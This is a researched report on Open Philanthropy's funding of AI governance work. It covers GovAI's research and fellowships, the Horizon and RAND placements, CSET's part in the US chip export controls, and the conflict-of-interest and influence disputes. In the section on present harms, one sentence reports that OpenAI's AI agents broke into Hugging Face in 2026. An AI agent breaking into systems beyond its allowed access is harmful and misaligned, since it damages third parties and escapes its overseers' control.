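These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by the increase of 0.85 percentage points), so the result depends heavily on how bad a very rare event would be. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and arrived at similar middle estimates, though all were very uncertain. Their agreement is only modest reassurance, because in another study that Righetti worked on, AI models had already passed capability thresholds that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030. Still, an official can dispute individual steps in Righetti's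 model, which is much harder to do with a general warning about bioterrorism. GovAI plans to use its work on biological risk to inform the thresholds at which companies should add protections.

Alan Chan and colleagues worked on AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks such as making phone calls or buying goods. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, they argued that training an agent to behave well is not enough, because the people it deals with still don't know who will be held responsible if its user orders something illegal. They proposed shared technical systems outside the agent to link its actions to a user, shape how it deals with others, and detect and repair harm. An identity check, for example, could build on OpenID, an existing standard for logging in to websites. Chan later studied whether the European Union's AI Act requires labels on what agents do, and has begun to engage with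 the EU's code of practice on that part of the law.

Amelia Michael's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compared the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center in the United States and the United Arab Emirates and found the totals similar. Energy is cheaper in the United States, but construction costs more and permits take longer. Michael concluded that inherently lower costs probably don't explain American companies' interest in the UAE, and suggested subsidies or a hedge against American delays as other explanations. The UAE had no data center of that size yet, and her model left out differences in how long it takes to connect to the grid, which could matter a great deal to a company trying to build quickly. GovAI discussed the cost of American data centers with US policymakers, but it doesn't report that any decision changed as a result.

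GovAI's clearest influence was through Anderljung, its director of policy and research, who was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. The code sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. His role is good evidence that the people writing it valued GovAI's expertise, though it is hard to know how the code would have differed without him.

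All of this research came out after Karnofsky left the foundation, so his grants contributed to it only indirectly, through the organization they helped build. Such research can also take years to publish. One GovAI paper from 2025 reports surveys of local US officials from 2022 and 2023, when he was still at the foundation.

### The fellowships

GovAI's main training program is a three-month fellowship. Each fellow does a research project with a supervisor, attends seminars and meets people working in the field. GovAI ran the program twice a year when it relaunched as a nonprofit. In 2025 it ran two rounds in London and, for the first time, one in Washington.

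GovAI's annual report gives the number of fellows in 2025 as 74 in Garfinkel's introduction and 81 in the chapter on training. The chapter reports a 125 percent increase, which implies 36 fellows in 2024. Applications nearly doubled, from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, so GovAI had more than 200 applications for each place on either count. GovAI has since reported more than 100 fellows a year.

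GovAI also has a smaller, year-long program for research scholars, which had 15 participants in 2025. Some went on temporary assignment to the UK's technology department or to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. A third program, a part-time online course in AI policy, had 16 graduates that year.

About 60 percent of the fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the others were in graduate school, in temporary jobs or in other fields, including technical AI safety. Former fellows and scholars have worked for the US Senate, the Department of Commerce, the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office. Others joined companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or think tanks, including CSET.

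The 60 percent figure shows that many fellows stay in the field, but GovAI doesn't compare them with similar people who missed out. An organization that picks fewer than one applicant in 200 will choose many people who would have found good jobs anyway. GovAI could learn more by following the applicants who narrowly missed a place and counting how many were working in AI governance a year later. It has recently built its first full database of alumni careers, which would give it half of that comparison.

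### Other funders and what the money caused

Open Philanthropy was GovAI's main funder in the early years, though never its only one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, recommended $276,000 for Dafoe's program, according to its *Governance of AI Programme*. By July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Open Philanthropy gave about 80 percent of the combined total from those three funders.

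GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. The foundation's known grants from the first half of 2025 equal about half of that amount, although some of the money may be for later years. Other donors included Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and again the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund gave $756,000, most of it from a matching pledge, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*.

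About 60 percent of GovAI's spending in 2025 went to staff costs, including payments to fellows. With half as much money, it could hardly have hired so many researchers or trained so many fellows unless other donors had stepped in. It is therefore reasonable to credit the foundation with much of GovAI's size, but harder to credit it with GovAI's existence, because Dafoe's group was already at work a year before the first grant. Some of the growth had little to do with any donor. Fellowship applications rose more than a hundredfold in the three years to 2024, according to GovAI, and much of that surely reflects the public's sudden interest in AI.

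GovAI also had close ties to its main funder. After the relaunch, its advisory board included Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Muehlhauser's at Open Philanthropy, and Toner, who was still on GovAI's board in early 2026. As with CSET, these ties made the foundation a less detached judge of the results.

When GovAI announced that Dafoe would remain its co-leader after moving to DeepMind, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that an employee of a Google company would be helping to run research on how to regulate such companies. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of related decisions. By the relaunch Dafoe was only an adviser, and GovAI had a policy of not taking money from private companies. The funders it named for 2025 were all philanthropic. Its ties to industry now come mostly from advising AI companies on their safety rules and from some of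 its fellows going on to work for them.

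## How funded people and ideas reached government, and the dispute over influence

People and ideas funded by Open Philanthropy reached government in three ways: researchers wrote reports and briefed officials, institutions lent their staff to government, and fellowships paid newcomers to work in government. Institutions usually lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets universities and nonprofits send employees to federal agencies for a limited time. The home institution typically keeps paying them, and the government sometimes reimburses it.

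### Horizon and RAND

In 2021 Open Philanthropy advertised a fellowship for people who wanted to try working on US technology policy, especially AI and biotechnology. It offered placements in executive agencies, Congress and think tanks. Open Philanthropy expected most fellows to have no policy experience, so they trained part-time for eight weeks, or full-time for three weeks if they were going to Congress. Fellows then had to persuade an office to take them, and received introductions and interview coaching to help. Those in Congress could expect to help draft legislation.

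The foundation set aside $2,869,940 for the 2022 cohort, including the cost of running the program. That is about $190,000 for each of the 15 fellows Open Philanthropy lists. Ten fellows went to think tanks and other nonprofits, including CSET. Three joined executive agencies and two worked in the Senate, so the program's direct reach into government was small at first.

Consultants ran the fellowship until they could set up their own organization, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, had worked at CSET. By October 2023 Horizon had fellows with three senators leading the work on AI legislation and with a fourth who had proposed licensing AI companies, Bordelon (2023) found in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Other fellows were at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. The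 Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, and counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

Offices took the fellows because they had few technical staff of their own. TechCongress, an older program, received seven offers for each fellow it selected in 2020. Zwetsloot told Bordelon that he hoped government would eventually employ enough experts to make such fellowships unnecessary.

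The gifts to the research organization RAND depended more on one man, Matheny, who became its president in 2022 after leaving the White House. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion. He put it into policy training and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023). Another $10.5 million came in October, partly for a new center on China, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Bordelon reported that RAND also received $10 million for biosecurity in May 2023. Open Philanthropy lists that gift as $14 million, probably because it added to the original amount. Using the $14 million figure, the gifts total $32.5 million, including $2.5 million from May 2025 recorded in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives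 (2025)* (2025).

The foundation had named its reliance on Matheny as a weakness of the CSET grant. It deliberately accepted the same reliance when it funded RAND, explaining that his earlier work had impressed it.

### The limits on chip exports to China

The clearest case of funded people and ideas reaching government is the US attempt to keep advanced chips from China. It began with research. In 2020 and early 2021 several CSET scholars published proposals about China's access to computing power, most of which WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* describes:

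- In February 2020 Tarun Chhabra and a coauthor recommended that the United States and its allies coordinate the terms on which they exported leading AI chips to China.
- In April Saif Khan argued for controls on chipmaking equipment, so that China would go on depending on democracies for the best chips.
- In August Ben Buchanan warned that the United States was probably running out of time to restrain China's access to computing power.
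- In January 2021 Khan (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, mapped where the United States and its allies had the most leverage. A companion brief, CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, identified "chokepoints" such as equipment and design software that China could buy only from them.

All three men and Matheny went on to work on AI policy in the Biden White House. Matheny brought Buchanan in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, according to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained. Buchanan later became the White House special adviser on AI.

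One former official told WIRED that Chhabra and Matheny's work to keep chipmaking tools out of China began as early as the presidential transition. In 2022 the two had breakfast with Alan Estevez, the new head of export controls at the Commerce Department, and told him they were planning something big. Matheny left the White House that June, four months before the export controls came out. Several former officials credited Chhabra's skill and determination with getting the controls adopted.

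On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the means to make them. Exporters now needed a license for the most powerful AI chips, for anything bound for a Chinese supercomputer, and for supplies to factories in China that made advanced chips, including logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or newer. Officials would normally refuse the license if a Chinese company owned the factory. Americans also needed a license to help such factories, and some of the rules applied to goods made abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gave China's military modernization and human rights abuses as the reasons.

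The 2022 rules went further than part of CSET's published advice. Khan wanted China to keep buying foreign chips and lose only the tools to make its own. Some officials decided this was no longer enough, and the rules cut off the best chips too. Some of them told WIRED they were explicitly thinking of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. Others worried about hacking, bioweapons or hypersonic missiles.

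There is good evidence that people from CSET shaped the policy. They published much of the reasoning, took the relevant jobs and then worked on the rules. Estevez also remembers the White House pushing to restrict more items than his own department wanted, which suggests the CSET people affected how broad the rules were. Much of this evidence comes from former officials describing their own achievements, but the papers and job titles are on record.

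The claim that the controls depended on Open Philanthropy's money is an inference, and some tightening was likely without it. The first Trump administration had already cut Huawei off from American chips, blacklisted China's leading chipmaker and worked with the Netherlands to restrict the most advanced equipment. Estevez, a Pentagon veteran, would have wanted China's military to lag behind regardless of what happened in AI. CSET probably made the tightening earlier and broader by giving people who knew the chip industry a place to work out a plan before they took office. There is no evidence that the foundation asked for the controls, and its argument for funding CSET had been about accidents and arms races.

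Claims of influence on later rules are weaker. Matheny told a RAND meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls," according to the Washington Examiner, but he was promoting RAND's work to its own staff. Horizon's profiles describe one fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee who worked in support of export controls and another who studied them at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks had a Horizon fellow in his office, and in 2025 he introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying top chips. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped write it.

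### What became of the controls

In January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict exports of their own chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration tightened the 2022 controls in October 2023, after Nvidia designed a chip for China that stayed just within the limits, and again in December 2024.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the administration issued a separate rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration rescinded it that May. The Washington Examiner wrote in 2026 that Trump had rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports," which is true of the January 2025 rule but not of the 2022 controls, most of which were still in force when WIRED reviewed them in August 2025.

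Trump has since loosened export controls for particular chips. In 2025 he restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, then promised licenses in return for a share of the revenue. Buchanan called this "a unilateral surrender." Nvidia later began shipping the more powerful H200, though Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that exports had so far been "minimal," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

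The policy changed again on November 16, 2026, when the Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training AI on American chips in other countries' data centers. The rule also requires new licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Three days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met warmly in Shenzhen but did not settle their dispute over chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

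### Did the controls ease the rivalry?

In 2019 Open Philanthropy had worried about officials who cared only about staying ahead. Three years later, as the controls were taking shape, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible." His position was very close to the attitude the foundation had hoped good advice would moderate, and people from the center it had funded were helping to put it into practice.

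The controls did sharpen the rivalry in one respect. China invested more in its own advanced chips while American firms lost market share, according to *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also cites analysts who see the new chip rule as a threat to a fragile détente between the two governments.

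But a policy can worsen relations and still reduce the danger. If China has much less computing power, American developers have a longer lead and can spend more of it on safety. This helps only if the controls preserve the lead and the developers use it for safety.

Experts disagree even about how the controls affect the US lead over China. Estevez has said that computing power remains a key constraint on China and that selling it advanced chips will narrow the gap, according to Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race with Relaxed US Controls* (2026). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed overly strict controls for helping Huawei catch up, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*. Both men were defending their own side's policy, and Estevez now also sits on CSET's advisory board. Gina Raimondo's view is more telling because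 she issued the controls as commerce secretary and later called holding China back "a fool's errand" and the controls mere "speed bumps."

The controls are therefore a success if the test is whether funded experts can influence a major decision. So far, they look more like a failure by the 2019 standard, which was whether advice would make a dangerous race less likely. Open Philanthropy's standard had changed by 2025, when it thought it very important for democracies to stay ahead.

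### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Much of the criticism of the foundation's influence concerns its links to two companies that AI policy affects. Bordelon reported most of them in 2023:

- **OpenAI.** Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky took a seat on its board, which he held until 2021. A year before the grant, OpenAI's Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company.
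- **Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic.** He took part in its $124 million funding round in 2021. In 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.
- **Anthropic's board.** In October 2023 Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's grantmaking on AI governance, was one of its four members.
- **Karnofsky's family and work.** He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He now works there himself.
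- **Matheny.** In September 2023 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the company's directors.

Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine said that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He called the idea that money motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees "misguided." Moskovitz had promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and the 2025 transfer made that promise more credible.

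These replies address personal profit but not divided loyalty. A director has a duty to the company even if he owns no shares in it. For example, Muehlhauser recommended the October 2023 gift to RAND while he was on Anthropic's board, and Matheny, who had just become an Anthropic trustee, decided how to spend it. RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's role for conflicts and that he was a "financially disinterested trustee." Nothing suggests that either man used the gift to help Anthropic, but outsiders could not verify this.

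The transfer also gave a charity a financial interest in Anthropic's success. The $500 million figure predates the company's stock market listing in November 2026, so it is a poor guide to the stake's current value. Stan argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Berger expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list. Even a funder that doesn't seek profit would then have more to give away when the companies it watches do well.

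### Long-term risks and present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that the focus on speculative dangers was "almost like a caricature" of reality. She feared it would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction." He argued that Congress might act on AI only once before moving on, so work on one set of risks could displace work on another.

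Levine answered that many of the foundation's grantees didn't share its worries about catastrophe. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that analysts could and should discuss both kinds of risk at once. CSET's Tessa Baker said the center had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasized present harms.

CSET's publications support Baker, since only a modest part of them dealt with transformative AI. Hiday's answer is weaker, because Venkatasubramanian was talking about how much Congress can take in, which analysts can't change. But neither critic had clear evidence that Congress would have done more about bias or privacy without the fellows. Both also had an audience in Washington, where Raji had attended a Senate forum on AI a month earlier.

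She also thought that her side couldn't match the money and organization of effective altruists. She may have been right, but corporate lobbying was a much larger contest. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times the cost of the first fellowship cohort.

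The charge that concerns about uncontrolled AI are science fiction is much less convincing now. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving funds, to help investigate. Although one such incident doesn't establish that AI threatens human survival, it shows that people had good reason to study uncontrolled AI before it caused trouble.

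### Licensing

Raji also objected that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, which would "entrench" existing monopolies. People with Open Philanthropy's support promoted licensing. Matheny recommended it to Congress, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose work the foundation had funded, also argued for it. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND wrote a detailed licensing proposal and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. Hiday said Alstott made this request because the proposal wasn't final, and that Open Philanthropy's money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations.

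Levine argued that the rules would do the opposite of what Raji feared, because they would cover only the most powerful models. The costs would then fall on rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and not on start-ups with less dangerous systems. This is true of start-ups that stay small, but one that tried to catch up with the leaders, as Raji wanted start-ups to be able to do, would have to meet the same requirements with less money and fewer lawyers.

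The two companies also disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to require licenses, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed the idea because it "looks like picking winners." Their disagreement makes it less likely that the foundation's network was simply pursuing its industry allies' wishes. Anthropic later became the first target of something like licensing. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on the company, "effectively creating a licensing regime," according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The controls led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. That supports Levine's point that such rules can hurt the leading companies, though a dispute with one company is a poor test of how a general licensing system would affect its smaller rivals.

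### Fellows and borrowed officials

Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, objected to the fellowships, telling Bordelon that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws from which its backers could gain. One Horizon fellow had worked at OpenAI right before joining the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing law. Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether the fellow was helping with the law, and said only that the senator made his own decisions.

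Zwetsloot replied that the program did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Levine added that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became independent. But in its August 2022 description of the program, the foundation said it would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. The program could have recruited from a sympathetic pool without screening anyone for their beliefs.

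Stretton's rule would be hard to apply strictly. Open Philanthropy has views on most of AI policy, so its fellows would have little left to do. Disclosure is more practical. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted offices to reveal fully where such fellows come from. Horizon names its fellows publicly, but Zwetsloot didn't answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

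In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, took up the complaint in a letter to the commerce secretary. Cruz (2024) noted that agencies had completed a long list of tasks under President Biden's AI order after hiring only 150 people, and suggested that borrowed staff might have done the work. He accused Moskovitz of paying the salaries of officials at the National Security Council and two departments, and concluded that large "AI technology companies" were shaping policy from inside the government.

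The letter was mostly a request for information. It cited a newspaper report for the claim about Moskovitz and did not show that any borrowed official had favored a company. Cruz's point about secrecy was stronger, because agencies don't have to report these assignments to the government's personnel office.

The documents the Washington Examiner published in April 2026 weaken part of his case. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan while he worked in the White House, but the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost, not CSET's donors. Buchanan said that he had broken no legal or ethical rules and had taken direction only from the president and his senior aides. He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the law to hire AI experts.

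The newspaper still saw a possible conflict, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Anthropic later urged Trump to keep the export controls. The policy is unlikely to have begun as a favor to the company, because CSET's scholars argued for restricting China's chip supply in 2020, before Anthropic was founded in 2021. The connection became closer when Chhabra later left government to lead Anthropic's national security policy. His move shows how easily people pass between the funded institutes, the White House and the company, and it may give officials a reason to stay on good terms with a future employer.

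Cruz also challenged GovAI, asking the Justice Department in November 2024 to investigate whether it should have registered as a foreign agent, because it was based in Britain and tried to influence American policy. His letter, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), is also evidence of GovAI's reach. GovAI staff had met policymakers in Washington and spoken at a Senate forum, and a draft federal guide to managing the misuse of AI cited GovAI's work several times. Cruz complained that GovAI cared too much about unemployment and inequality, although Raji and Venkatasubramanian had accused the same network of paying too little attention to harms of that kind.
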